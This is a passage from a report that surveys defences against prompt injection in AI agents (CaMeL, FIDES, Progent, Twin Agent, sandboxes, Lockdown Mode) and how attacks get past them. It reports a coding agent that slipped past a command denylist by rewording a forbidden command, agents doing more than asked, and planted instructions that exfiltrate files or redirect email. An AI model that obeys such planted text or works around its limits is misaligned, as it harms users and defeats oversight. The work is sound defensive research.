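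An instruction in the notes to delete files now has no effect, because the quarantined model has no tool for deleting them and the privileged model never reads the instruction. Willison allowed an answer to pass directly between the models only if it was a choice from a fixed list of categories, because the controller can check that the answer is on the list.

But an attacker may not need another tool, because the plan already sends a document to whatever address the notes contain. If the attacker gets the quarantined model to return a different address, the assistant follows its plan and mails the document to the attacker. Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind described this flaw in 2025.

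Willison had expected other problems with the design, which he called "pretty bad". It is complicated to build, and a single programming mistake that lets outside text reach the privileged model removes the protection. An attacker might also persuade the user to copy private data out by hand.

### CaMeL on the running example

Debenedetti and colleagues proposed CaMeL, which adds a record of where every value came from. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, called it the first defence he had seen that claimed strong guarantees. The privileged model begins by writing a complete program from the user's request alone, before any part of the system opens the notes. For the request about Bob, it might look like this:

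```python
notes = find_latest_meeting_notes()
name = ask_quarantined("Which document did Bob request?", notes)
address = ask_quarantined("What is Bob's email address?", notes)
document = fetch_document(name)
send_email(to=address, attachment=document)
```

CaMeL runs the program in its own interpreter, which accepts only a restricted form of Python. The quarantined model answers the two questions, but it can't call any tools, and its answers can't add a line to the program.

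As the program runs, the interpreter tags each value with its sources and the people who may read it (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026, *CaMeLoT*). A value computed from another keeps a link to it, so `address`, which came from `notes`, counts as untrusted.

Before running the last line, the interpreter checks the tool call against a policy, a short piece of ordinary code that receives the call, its arguments and their tags. Willison's example policy allows email only to a trusted recipient. The address from the notes isn't trusted, so CaMeL can ask the user to approve it before sending the email.

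The user gets the same question even when nobody has tampered with the notes, because Bob's genuine address also came from them. CaMeL blocks mail to an address from the notes until the user agrees, but it doesn't detect attacks, so the user still has to notice if the address is wrong.

A better program would look up Bob's address in the user's contacts. The address would then come from a trusted source, so CaMeL could send the mail without asking the user for approval, and an address planted in the notes would have no effect. The quarantined model would still read the notes, but only to find the document's name.

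An attacker could still change the document's name to that of a payroll file. The tags for permitted readers help here, because a policy can require that the recipient already has permission to read the attachment. If Bob has no access to the payroll file, CaMeL won't send it. But people often send a document when the recipient can't open it yet, and the user then has to approve an exception. The policy also doesn't stop an attacker from swapping one file that Bob may read for another, such as an outdated draft.

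### What CaMeL costs

Narisetty and colleagues report that, with OpenAI's o3 model, CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. No attack of the kind it was built to stop succeeded. CaMeL used about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens as the undefended agent.

CaMeL reduces task completion far more with other models. *Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) tested it with Gemini 2.5 Flash, and it completed 30.9% of the tasks, half the undefended agent's 61.9%. To save computing time, the test allowed three attempts at a working program instead of ten, but CaMeL's developers had also reported only about 35%. Completion is probably low because the privileged model has to write a correct program for data it hasn't seen, which is hard for a weaker model.

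The design also has an unexpected privacy benefit. Extracting an address is easier than planning a task, so the quarantined model can be small enough to run on the user's own computer. The company that supplies the privileged model then never receives the notes.

The CaMeL paper doesn't claim to have solved prompt injection. Someone has to write and update the policies, and users who see too many approval requests may start to accept them all. Willison, with two decades of experience in application security, was nervous about any design that asks ordinary users to think about security policies.

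CaMeL's policies also check only one tool call at a time. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a security team's agent that must resolve or escalate every incident ticket before it finishes. The agent breaks this rule by leaving out a call, so checking individual calls cannot detect the violation. Their extension, CaMeLoT, maps the program's possible paths and checks each one against the rule before any tool runs. If a path breaks the rule, the privileged model receives it and tries to repair the program. CaMeLoT simplifies loops to keep the map finite, so it may reject some safe programs.

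### Labels that follow the data

A program written in advance suits tasks where the user's request makes the steps clear. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) describes FIDES, a system designed to let the agent choose each step as it works. FIDES labels all the data the agent handles. An *integrity* label shows whether the data came from a trusted source, and a *confidentiality* label shows who may read it.

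The conversation takes on the labels of what the model has read. If that includes one untrusted email, the whole conversation counts as untrusted, and the policy can refuse to let the agent send mail to an outside address. Confidentiality labels combine by keeping only the readers that both sources have in common:

readers(A and B) = readers(A) ∩ readers(B)

If Ana, Bob and Chen may read the meeting notes, and Bob and Dana may read the budget, only Bob may read a summary of both.

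Used alone, these labels would leave the agent unable to do much, because it would lose its mail tool as soon as it read the notes. FIDES therefore puts a tool result in a variable if reading it would change the conversation's label. The model can pass the variable to another tool without reading its contents. If the task depends on those contents, a quarantined model can answer a question about them in a fixed format, such as yes or no, which leaves little or no room for a planted instruction. A policy can then accept that answer where it would reject free text.

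With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo. With those policies on and GPT-4o as the model, it also completed 8% more tasks on average than a basic agent, which puts every tool result straight into the conversation. With OpenAI's o1, the gain was 16%. When Costa and colleagues turned the policy checks off, FIDES did 6.3% worse than the basic agent because of its extra steps. Attacks also worked against FIDES without the checks, so hiding data in variables was not enough alone.

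### Rules on each tool call

To use CaMeL or FIDES, a company has to replace the part of its agent that plans the work. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) instead puts a separate program between an existing agent and its tools. The program checks every tool call against a list of rules, each of which names a tool and limits its arguments, and blocks any call that matches no rule.

Writing rules by hand for every request would take too long, so a language model writes them from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. This model also reads tool results, so an attacker could fool it. Progent therefore uses a solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, to check whether each proposed change would allow anything the current rules forbid. If it would, the change needs approval. Otherwise, Progent adopts it automatically.

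The developer can set Progent to ask a person about expansions, refuse them all or accept them all, though accepting them all gives up most of the protection. In AgentDojo, only 6% of the proposed changes needed approval.

In the running example, if the user types Bob's address, Progent can write a rule that permits mail only to that address. If the address is only in the notes, the rules have to leave the recipient unrestricted or change after the agent has read the notes. Progent checks the address in a tool call but, as Narisetty and colleagues note, doesn't track where it came from. CaMeL could at least warn the user that the address came from an untrusted file.

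Shi and colleagues tested Progent against fixed attacks. On AgentDojo, 39.9% of the attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On ASB, another set of agent tests, the rates were 70.3% without it and 3.9% with it.

### Agents that do less

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, who came from Google, IBM, several universities and smaller companies, doubted that a general-purpose agent could give reliable guarantees while it depended on current language models. They advised developers to build agents for narrower jobs and described six patterns for doing so:

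| Pattern | How the agent works | What planted text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing, if it is in the results |
| Plan, then execute | The model chooses its tool calls before it reads outside data | Change what a permitted email contains |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer | Get its own document wrongly classified |
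| Dual LLM | Willison's privileged and quarantined models share the work | Change a value that the plan uses |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program first, as in CaMeL | Change what a permitted email contains |
| Context minimisation | The system removes the user's message once it has produced, say, a database query | Influence that first query |

Suppose an agent must find this month's invoices in a folder and email them to the accounts department. In an ordinary agent, instructions in one malicious file could make the model send other files too. In the map-reduce design, a separate model reads each file and outputs only whether it is an invoice. A malicious file can still be wrongly counted as an invoice, but an attacker could achieve the same by putting a fake invoice in the folder.

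The action selector gives the strongest protection and the least freedom. A customer-service assistant built this way might only be able to fetch a link to the customer's last order or show the page for changing a password. Many companies may need no more than that. For a shop like the one in the vm2 example, choosing this design would be like writing the calculator instead of trying to confine the whole programming language.

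The last pattern concerns a different attacker, the user. Someone who asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote might try to persuade it to offer a large discount. If the system turns the request into a search of current offers and then deletes the message, the model that writes the reply never receives the user's attempt at persuasion.

### A hundred characters between two agents

These patterns suit software repair badly because a programming agent can't plan every step in advance. It has to run the code, read the error, change something and try again. Hu and colleagues designed Twin Agent for this kind of work. An Explore Agent reads everything, including a bug report that a stranger may have written, but can't run commands. A Safe Agent changes the code but never sees the bug report.

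Before each step, the Explore Agent may send the Safe Agent a hint of at most 100 characters. The Explore Agent can see what the Safe Agent has already done, so it only has to supply what is missing. A detector checks every hint for planted instructions, and the Safe Agent's prompt includes an instruction not to treat hints as commands.

Hu and colleagues tested this on 232 programming tasks with instructions planted in the bug reports, using GPT-5.2:

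| Design | Bugs fixed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| One undefended agent | 61.2% | 97.0% |
| Two agents that can't communicate | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Twin Agent | 62.5% | 0.0% |

Twin Agent cost about twice as much to run as the single agent. On AgentDojo, with hints of up to 200 characters, it completed about as many tasks overall as an undefended agent. But it did much worse on tasks set in the messaging service Slack, completing 66.7% compared with the undefended agent's 90.5%.

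Hu and colleagues then built an adaptive attack, which took over the Explore Agent every time and made it send hints they had optimised. The detector missed at least one of these hints in 57 of the 232 tasks, and the Safe Agent carried out the attack in 11 of those, or 4.7% of the total. When they repeated the 11 tasks five times each, none of the attacks worked again. That suggests chance played a part, but a single success is enough for an attacker to change a company's code.

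These results are promising for work that CaMeL handles poorly. But Twin Agent still depends on the Safe Agent resisting any instruction that fits into a hint, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge that it has no formal guarantee. With longer hints, the agent fixed more bugs, but attacks also succeeded more often. By this report's definitions, Twin Agent is partly a replacement and partly a very strict guardrail.

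| Design | What still holds if an attacker fools the model | Reported cost | Does the agent need rebuilding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | Outside text can't add tool calls, and policies limit where data can go | 77% of tasks instead of 84% with o3, and almost three times the tokens | Yes |
| FIDES | Policies block risky actions that depend on untrusted data | 6.3% lower performance from its extra steps | Yes, the planning part |
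| Progent | The agent can't gain permissions without approval | Up to 7 percentage points fewer AgentDojo tasks, in tests by Ma and colleagues | No |
| Twin Agent | Outside text reaches the agent with tools only through short hints | About twice the cost on programming tasks | Slightly |

### Do they withstand adaptive attacks?

Most of these figures come from tests with fixed attacks, which had also made twelve defences look strong before they were broken. Checks on actions may hold up better, because the attacker must reach the goal using only calls that the rules allow, whereas getting past a classifier is enough to succeed. Researchers have to test whether this is much harder in practice.

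In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues tried it on Progent. They used Qwen2.5-7B, a small model with public weights, both as the agent and as the model that writes the rules. Their adaptive attack went after the rule writer by presenting the malicious action as a routine step that already had approval. These are the attack success rates, averaged over three runs:

| Tasks | No defence | Progent, fixed attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
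|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Email and calendar | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

The adaptive attack did slightly worse than the fixed one. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that its milder wording, meant for the rule writer, also made the agent less likely to obey. If so, the poor result is due as much to a weak attack as to a strong defence.

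The researchers list further limits. The study used one small model, one handwritten attack and eight user tasks from each group. The agent ignored every attack in the email and calendar tasks even without a defence, so only the other two groups provide evidence about Progent. The researchers did not try an attack that used only permitted tools, which is the obvious next step for a determined attacker. Their company also builds security tools of this type, although it had little to gain from publishing such a cautious account.

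With Progent, the agent in this setting completed 27.1% of its tasks under attack, compared with 45.2% without it, and needed about 15 times as many model calls per task.

Ma and colleagues provide a second test with AutoDojo's automated attacks. On a GPT-4o-mini agent, 7.7% of these attacks succeeded against Progent. Adapting the attacks restored their success against PIGuard and the other classifiers, but not against Progent. With Progent or DRIFT in place, the attack success rate was at most 11% in every group of AgentDojo tasks, even those where the user let outside text decide what the agent should do. In those tasks, both systems often allowed the agent only to read, so an attacker's request to change something failed however it was worded.

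### Harder tasks

The same caution can stop the agent from doing its job. AgentDyn, a test set that Li and colleagues published in 2026, has 60 tasks in software projects, shopping and everyday errands. They are more open-ended than AgentDojo's. Ma and colleagues measured how many tasks the agents completed when nobody was attacking:

| Defence | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 36.7% |
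| DRIFT | 18.3% | 18.3% |
| Progent | Below 7% | Below 7% |

On AgentDojo, Progent had cost at most seven percentage points. On AgentDyn, it stopped the agents from completing nearly everything they could otherwise do.

CaMeL did even worse. Li and colleagues reported that it completed no tasks with any model they tried. They also reported no successful attacks, but that means little because an agent that does nothing can't do harm. Ma and colleagues left CaMeL out of their own AgentDyn tests because each group of tasks would have needed an extensive set of policies. CaMeL's failure to complete any tasks may therefore reflect missing policies more than a flaw in the design, but a company that adopts CaMeL has to write those policies too.

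One design, ROPE, kept most of its usefulness on AgentDyn. It tracks where each sensitive detail of a tool call came from and blocks the call if that detail came from outside text instead of the user. Several of the researchers who ran these tests also developed ROPE, so an independent test would be stronger evidence.

### Plans that depend on outside text

Costa and colleagues offer a way to tell which tasks these designs handle well. They call a task *data independent* if the same sequence of tool calls works whatever the data are. Sending Bob the document from the notes is data independent if the agent can pass the document's name along without reading it. Working through a to-do list isn't, because the list determines which tools the agent needs.

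If strangers can edit that list, no label or program can show which entries the user would have wanted. The agent can ask the user to approve each action, which brings back the problem of tired users, or the developer can limit such tasks to actions that do little harm. Narisetty and colleagues consider this the deepest open problem in the field. It affects ordinary requests, such as adding a meeting to the calendar if an email proposes one.

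### When the label is wrong

A check on where data came from can fail if the record of its origin is wrong. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (Fei, Fei et al., 2026) shows that widely used software gets this record wrong. When a conversation grows too long for the model, the agent's software has a model summarise the earlier part. The researchers recorded 1,108 automatic summaries in two programming agents, Claude Code and Codex, and in every case the software inserted the summary as if it were a message from the user.

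Progent writes its rules from the latest user message. If that message is a summary that repeats text planted by an attacker, the rules may follow that text. In one test, the user gave the correct account for the rent, a planted notice gave a different account as plain information, and the user later asked the agent to pay. Rules based on the summary permitted payment to the attacker's account in 91% of cases with one rule-writing model and 59% with another, while rules based on the user's own words never permitted it.

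Fei and colleagues had changed Progent to write new rules for each request. The published version writes its rules once per session, at the first request, which avoids the problem but makes the agent much less useful in long sessions. It completed the second task in 7 of 60 sessions, compared with 41 of 60 when Progent wrote new rules for each request.

They fix this by storing each user message with a cryptographic tag when it arrives and giving the rule writer only those messages. The agent still reads the summary. When they repeated 40 attacked tasks this way, no attack succeeded.

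The repair can't help if the user asks the agent to pay whatever account an invoice names. Fei and colleagues proved a limit for any system that judges such a record by its text alone:

P(accept genuine) − P(accept forged) ≤ TV

TV is the total variation distance between the text the system receives with a genuine record and the text it receives with a forged one. Pant and colleagues applied the same measure to a model's internal numbers. If TV is 0.1 and the system accepts 95% of genuine invoices, it must accept at least 85% of forged ones. If the forgeries are perfect, it accepts both equally often. A better model doesn't change this, so the system needs other evidence, such as proof of who sent the invoice.

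Simpler mistakes can also mislabel data. If a user pastes a stranger's text into a request, the system will treat the whole request as the user's own words. According to Narisetty and colleagues, the deployed form of FIDES treats unlabeled data as trusted.

### Policies, side channels and false answers

Correct labels don't help if the policy checks the wrong thing. A Progent rule that limits a payment's amount but not its recipient lets the agent pay anyone. A rule that is too strict blocks ordinary work, as happened on AgentDyn. Java developers faced the same choice with the Security Manager, and many granted every permission to get their programs running. Having a model write the rules saves work, but someone still has to notice when they are wrong.

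Information can also leave without the agent sending it to anyone. Suppose an agent visits an outside website only if a private file contains a certain word. The site's owner can infer from the visit that the file contains that word. This is a *side channel*, like the timing differences that Spectre attacks measure. CaMeL's developers demonstrated two side channels in their own system, one of which leaked information through errors that an attacker could trigger. Tags that follow copied data miss such leaks because the program never copies the secret.

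Finally, checks on tool calls don't protect the text that the user reads. If the user asks for a summary of meeting notes, a sentence planted in the notes can make the summary false without any forbidden call. CaMeL explicitly excludes this problem from its aims. A user who believes the false summary may send the wrong document or pay the wrong account themselves, which no check on the agent's tools will stop.

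## What have makers of AI agents already withdrawn or redesigned?

Makers of AI agents have withdrawn a few guardrails and moved some boundaries to the operating system, much as browser makers did after Spectre. They have also added guardrails, sometimes to the same product. Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, dropped its list of forbidden commands in 2025. Anthropic put a sandbox around the commands that its coding agent runs, and n8n moved users' Python code out of its main program. Google and OpenAI have limited which websites and features an agent can use.

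### Cursor's forbidden commands

A programming agent does much of its work by running text commands on the user's computer. By default, Cursor asked the user to approve each command. Users who found this tedious could let the agent run commands automatically and keep a *denylist* of commands it must not run.

Like the word filter that one vm2 user suggested, a denylist misses other ways to write the same command. In *Agent Bypasses Denylist*, a thread on Cursor's forum, a user reported that the agent had started a forbidden program by writing the command slightly differently. The list failed even though nobody had attacked the agent, which was probably just trying to finish its task.

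Cursor replaced the denylist with an *allowlist* in version 1.3, according to a copy of the release notes on the unofficial site Cursor Fan (2025). A reply on Cursor's forum, in *Executes commands without permission*, confirmed that the "denylist is being deprecated". With an allowlist, the agent may run only the listed commands without asking. If the user forgets an entry, the agent asks an extra question, whereas a gap in a denylist lets a dangerous command through.

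But Cursor still had to predict what a command would do by reading its text. According to the US National Vulnerability Database's entry *CVE-2025-54131*, attackers could get past the allowlist too in versions before 1.3.

Cursor later added a sandbox, which some users disliked. The user who started the thread *No option to use allowlist without sandbox* wanted to decide which commands the agent could run, wherever it ran them, but found that this option was gone. In *Is Cursor Agent denylist not on settings UI now?*, another user complained that the agent could delete project files without asking, even in the sandbox. The sandbox may have been working as intended, since a programming agent has to be able to change the project's files. But unlike the denylist, it didn't make the agent ask this user before running a risky command.

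Tech Dev Notes' *Cursor Docs* (2026), a record of changes to Cursor's documentation, reports that by June 2026 Cursor's default mode was Auto-review. The documentation now described the allowlist and a classifier as "best-effort guardrails, not hard security boundaries". Unlike AngularJS's developers, who removed their sandbox, Cursor kept its allowlist but stopped presenting it as a firm security boundary.

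### Too many questions in Claude Code

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, could originally read files freely but needed the user's approval to change files, run commands or use the network. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that users approved about 93% of these requests. Most requests were probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless. But Anthropic also found that users paid less attention as the requests added up, a problem it noticed within weeks of launch.

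In October 2025, Anthropic introduced a sandbox that relies on features of macOS and Linux. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains that commands in the sandbox can change files only in the project's folder and connect only to approved servers. The limits also apply to any programs a command starts, which would be hard to predict from the command's text. Both limits are necessary because a hijacked agent could send out any file it can read without the network limit, and could escape the sandbox without the file limit.

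The sandbox cut permission requests by 84%, but Anthropic gave no figure for how many attacks it stopped. People might also read each request more carefully when there are fewer of them, though nobody seems to have published a test of that.

Users lost little, although at launch they had to turn the sandbox on themselves. They could still approve exceptions, which Anderson's reference monitor would not allow. A program outside the sandbox decides whether each command has to run inside it, and Anthropic acknowledges that a persuasive planted instruction or a tired user can get a command past that program.

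Anthropic has since added *auto mode*, in which a classifier approves commands in the user's place. The classifier blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands and misses about 17% of "overeager" actions, where the agent does more than the user wanted. Anthropic recommends auto mode as one safeguard inside a sandbox, not as a replacement for the sandbox.

### Leaks through permitted routes

In February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tested the company's staff by emailing an employee a prompt to run in Claude Code. The prompt looked like routine work, but one step asked Claude to send login details to an outside server. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs.

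This result looks very different from Anthropic's benchmark figures. On Gray Swan's tests, single attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time, and 5% to 6% succeeded after 100 adaptive attempts. The exercise may have used another model, but the main difference is probably that the instructions in the exercise came from the user. A classifier that compares the agent's actions with the user's request won't find a mismatch when the request itself is malicious. Blocking access to the login details or to the outside server would stop the leak regardless of who gave the instruction.

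Anthropic used stricter isolation for Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, because many Cowork users can't judge whether a command is safe. Cowork first ran in a *virtual machine*, a simulated computer with its own operating system. The virtual machine could reach only the folder the user had chosen, and the user's passwords stayed outside the virtual machine.

An outsider then reported a way to steal files without breaking the virtual machine. Cowork has to contact Anthropic's servers to work, so its network filter allowed that traffic. A malicious instruction planted in a file could make the agent upload the user's documents to the attacker's own Anthropic account. The filter checked where the data was going but not whose account would receive it. Anthropic's fix rejects any request without the session's own access token, so it works even if the planted instruction goes undetected.

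Isolation also caused practical problems. If the virtual machine failed to start, Cowork stopped working, so Anthropic moved planning outside it and left only code execution inside. Companies' security software couldn't monitor activity inside the virtual machine, so administrators had to rely on logs collected afterwards. According to a later Anthropic support page, Cowork now runs on Anthropic's servers by default. This keeps the agent's code off the user's computer, but users depend on Anthropic to keep customers' sessions separate.

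### n8n's Python code

n8n, the company that maintained its own copy of vm2, makes software for building automated workflows, some of which include AI agents. Users can add their own Python code to a workflow. n8n used to run it with Pyodide, a version of Python that works inside a JavaScript engine.

In May 2025, n8n put Pyodide in a sandbox and blocked an escape, according to release notes copied in Yarn's *1.93.0 (2025-05-12)* (2025). Seven months later, n8n dropped Pyodide, and the release notes in *2.0.0 (2025-12-08)* (2025) include the line "Make Pyodide unrunnable".

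n8n's replacement is a *task runner*, a separate program that runs the user's code in ordinary Python. n8n's *v2.0 Breaking changes* tells users to run Python in external mode, which puts the task runner in its own container. In its announcement, n8n called task runners "primarily a security feature".

n8n didn't convert users' old Python code, and one user found after updating that the code had disappeared from their workflows. The only remedy offered in *Python Code gone after Update to v2.x* was to restore a backup and copy the code back by hand. Some of the code also had to be rewritten because the new version lacked certain built-in variables and shorthand.

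n8n also turned off two other features by default, one of which let users run any command on the server. Administrators can turn them back on. They can even disable the task runner's security measures to keep an old function working, though n8n discourages this.

In the new design, n8n still tries to restrict what Python code can do inside the task runner, and researchers have repeatedly got past those restrictions. GitLab's *CVE-2026-25115* (2026) describes a February escape, and GitLab's *GHSA-jwm3-qcfw-c5pp* (2026) describes a June bypass of the code checker. Rapid7 lists another escape that let an attacker run any code in the task runner's container. The flaw in NVD's *CVE-2026-27494* arose because n8n had not sufficiently restricted some of Python's built-in objects, the same problem Victor Stinner had with pysandbox.

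The redesign reduces what an attacker can gain from an escape. In internal mode, n8n starts the task runner itself on the same server, and the flaw that NVD describes could give an attacker control of the whole n8n installation. In external mode, the attacker might reach other users' tasks in the same runner but not the rest of n8n. This is unusually direct evidence for the redesign, because the same flaw could do less damage when the runner was more isolated. It also shows that a separate process helps little if it can still access everything the main program can.

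After agents got past even strong isolation in 2026, OpenAI resumed training its most advanced models that October without live internet access, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Some companies have started to remove capabilities instead of screening each use of them. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) says that an agent working without supervision should have at most two of these properties in any one session:

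- It reads input from untrusted sources.
- It has access to private data or sensitive systems.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside world.

The assistant with the meeting notes has all three properties. Under Meta's rule, its developer would have to remove one or have a person approve its actions. Allowing it to email only trusted recipients would count as removing the third. The assistant could then still send Bob his document, but it could also still be tricked into sending him the wrong one.

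An agent can also change its combination during a task. It might search the web, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens a company's internal files. Even if the search results contain planted instructions, the agent can't send the files out.

The rule is easy to check because a developer needs to know only what the agent can do, not how well its model resists attacks. But it may be too permissive for agents without private data. Meta's example is an agent in a test environment, where an attack would achieve little. An agent that posts publicly under a company's name could do real damage without access to any private data.

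Meta warns that a user may approve a request without reading it, and the approval figures from Claude Code make this plausible. Meta also accepts that the rule won't fit some popular uses, such as agents that work in the background. It offered the rule as advice to developers and illustrated it with hypothetical agents, so the rule doesn't count as a change to a product.

OpenAI has since given its business customers similar advice. *Agent security in the enterprise* (August 2026) says that untrusted text must not be able to authorise an important action by itself, and that "Instructions alone are a weak defense". In one example, which involves no attacker, an agent that processes invoices notices that a subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it. The supplier and the amount are both permitted, so a rule that checks only the payment would allow the renewal, even though nobody asked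 the agent to sign a new contract.

### Fewer websites for Chrome's agent

An agent in a browser can act on any site where the user is logged in. If it reads a malicious page and then opens the user's bank site, it can carry information between sites that Site Isolation keeps apart. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes how Google planned to restrict this.

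For each task, Chrome keeps a list of sites the agent may read and another of sites where it may also click and type. An agent that collects ingredients from a recipe site and adds them to a basket on a grocery site needs access to those two sites but not to the user's email. Chrome can partly enforce the lists by never showing the model anything from other sites. A fixed rule also blocks any web address the model writes unless it is a known public one, because an address can contain private data.

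However, another model helps choose the sites on the lists. That model isn't given the web pages, so an instruction planted in a page can't reach it directly, but it can still be wrong about which sites a task needs. The first version was also simpler than the full design, tracking only the sites where the agent could act.

Google added several guardrails at once. One model checks each proposed action against the user's request, an idea taken partly from Willison's two-model design and CaMeL. A classifier scans every page for planted instructions. The agent also asks the user before opening a banking or medical site, and tries to ask before buying something or sending a message. As a result, the agent interrupts users more and sometimes can't open a site it needs. Google expected to adjust the limits once it saw how people used them.

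### Lockdown Mode

OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced Lockdown Mode, an optional setting that turns off features an attacker could use to extract data. Lockdown Mode came to business plans in February and to personal accounts in June.

In Lockdown Mode, ChatGPT gets only stored copies of pages from OpenAI's own network instead of browsing the live web, so a page request can't carry private data to an attacker's server. Users also lose Agent Mode, Deep Research, images in answers, file downloads and live connections to other services. Company administrators can still allow particular apps, but each one may again let private data out.

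Planted text in a stored page can still make an answer false, but the model has far fewer ways to send anything to the attacker. OpenAI says most people don't need this optional setting, and it helps only those who turn it on. For everyone else, OpenAI put "Elevated Risk" labels on some features, which doesn't reduce the risk and leaves users to judge it.

### Which changes removed a weakness?

None of these companies made a model that can't be fooled. The table counts a change as removing a weakness if it blocks some kind of damage without anyone having to recognise the attack:

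| Change | Result | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor's allowlist | Another wrapper | Cursor still had to interpret each command |
| Claude Code's sandbox | Removed a weakness, unless someone approves an exception | The operating system limits files and connections |
| Claude Code's auto mode | Another wrapper | A classifier judges each command |
| Cowork's virtual machine | Removed a weakness | The agent's code can't reach files outside the chosen folder |
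| n8n's external task runners | Removed a weakness | An escape stays inside the runner's container |
| Chrome's limits on sites | Some of both | The browser enforces the lists, but a model helps choose the sites |
| Chrome's action checker and page classifier | Another wrapper | Models judge actions and pages |
| Lockdown Mode | Removed a weakness for those who use it | The features that could leak data are off |
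| "Elevated Risk" labels | Another wrapper | Users have to judge the risk themselves |

The companies have published very little evidence of how well the changes work. Anthropic gave the most detail, including about its failures, but its main figure for the sandbox measures permission requests. Google said it measures attack success rates in Chrome after each engineering change, but its announcement didn't include any. OpenAI's announcement of Lockdown Mode had no test results either. Willison (2026) praised Anthropic's account partly because sandboxes rarely come with enough documentation for him to know how far to trust them.

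In *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, a University of Washington team used the agent in ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser, to steal data from one website through another. They found the conditions for the same attack in Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Perplexity's Comet, though the attack would work there only if a planted instruction first fooled the model.

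## When should a team stop adding guardrails and change the design?

The makers of AI agents have mostly done both at once, moving a boundary in one place and adding a classifier in another. A team with a limited budget may have to choose. The six warning signs from older software are a place to start:

| Sign | In agent guardrails | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers get past the repairs | Unmeasured | Companies don't publish which of their fixes later failed |
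| Bypasses arrive through unrelated features | Present | The same model can be much easier to attack when it controls a screen |
| The wrapper depends on a false assumption | Present | Classifiers need attacks to look different from ordinary text, and the best attacks don't |
| The protection makes the component unusable | Mostly absent | Some classifiers cost agents up to half their tasks, but Anthropic's command classifier blocks only about 0.4% of harmless commands |
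| Upkeep costs more while the benefit shrinks | Unmeasured | Companies publish falling attack success rates but not what the work costs them |
| Maintainers say the design can't be secured | Present | OpenAI and Anthropic both say they can't rule out prompt injection |

A good test result may not hold after a team adds a feature. According to VentureBeat, no attack on Claude Opus 4.6 worked in a restricted coding environment, even after 200 attempts. When the model controlled a graphical interface, a single attempt without safeguards worked 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, attackers had succeeded 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Anthropic has since replaced that model, but a team that had tested its agent on code and then let it control a graphical interface would have taken on a new risk without changing the model.

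OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) explains that classifiers placed between an agent and the outside world don't usually catch well-developed attacks. One such attack looked like a routine email about a company restructuring and worked half the time in OpenAI's test. OpenAI compares catching these messages to spotting a lie, often without the necessary context, which even a better classifier may lack.

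OpenAI's and Anthropic's admissions are less decisive than XmiliaH's was for vm2. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) calls prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Anthropic wrote in November 2025 that "No browser agent is immune". vm2's maintainers gave up on their design, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic accept that some attacks will succeed and intend to keep reducing the number.

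### The missing record of failed fixes

A vm2 advisory lists the flaw, the version that fixed it and often the earlier fix that had failed. Nobody seems to publish a comparable record for agent guardrails, although companies have the data for one. Anthropic adds each attack that succeeds against a current model to an internal library, which it uses to train later models and safeguards. It could publish the share of those attacks that worked again after the fix when slightly reworded. Outsiders could then compare that share with the roughly 7% of ordinary security fixes that don't fully remove a flaw.

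The closest substitute comes from two Anthropic tests of Claude Opus 4.5 as a browser agent. In the November 2025 test, an attacker had 100 attempts in each environment, and Anthropic's new safeguards cut the attack success rate from 8.0% to 1.4%. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* describes a later test in which professional testers supplied stronger attacks. These succeeded 17.6% of the time against the model without safeguards and 16.7% of the time with the strongest safeguards from November 2025. The safeguards therefore reduced successful attacks by more than 80% in the first test and by about 5% in the second.

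The two tests used different settings as well as different attacks, so this comparison is rough. Anthropic has since improved its safeguards. With the newer ones, no attack in the stronger test succeeded against Claude Opus 5, and 0.3% succeeded against Claude Fable 5. We can't tell from this whether the new safeguards will last longer than the old ones did.

The signs are therefore inconclusive. Classifiers depend on a false assumption, but the models behind them keep improving, and most guardrails leave the agent usable. People who have studied the same evidence recommend three different courses of action.

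### Redesign, because detection gives no guarantee

CaMeL's developers, Simon Willison and the security expert Bruce Schneier all doubt that anyone can make current models reliable by teaching them to recognise attacks. According to Narisetty and colleagues, a defence that fails more often as attempts accumulate "reduces incidents; it does not bound them". In August 2025, Anthropic reported that it had cut the success rate of attacks on its browser agent, when acting without supervision, from 23.6% to 11.2%. Willison (2025) called the lower figure "still a catastrophic failure rate".

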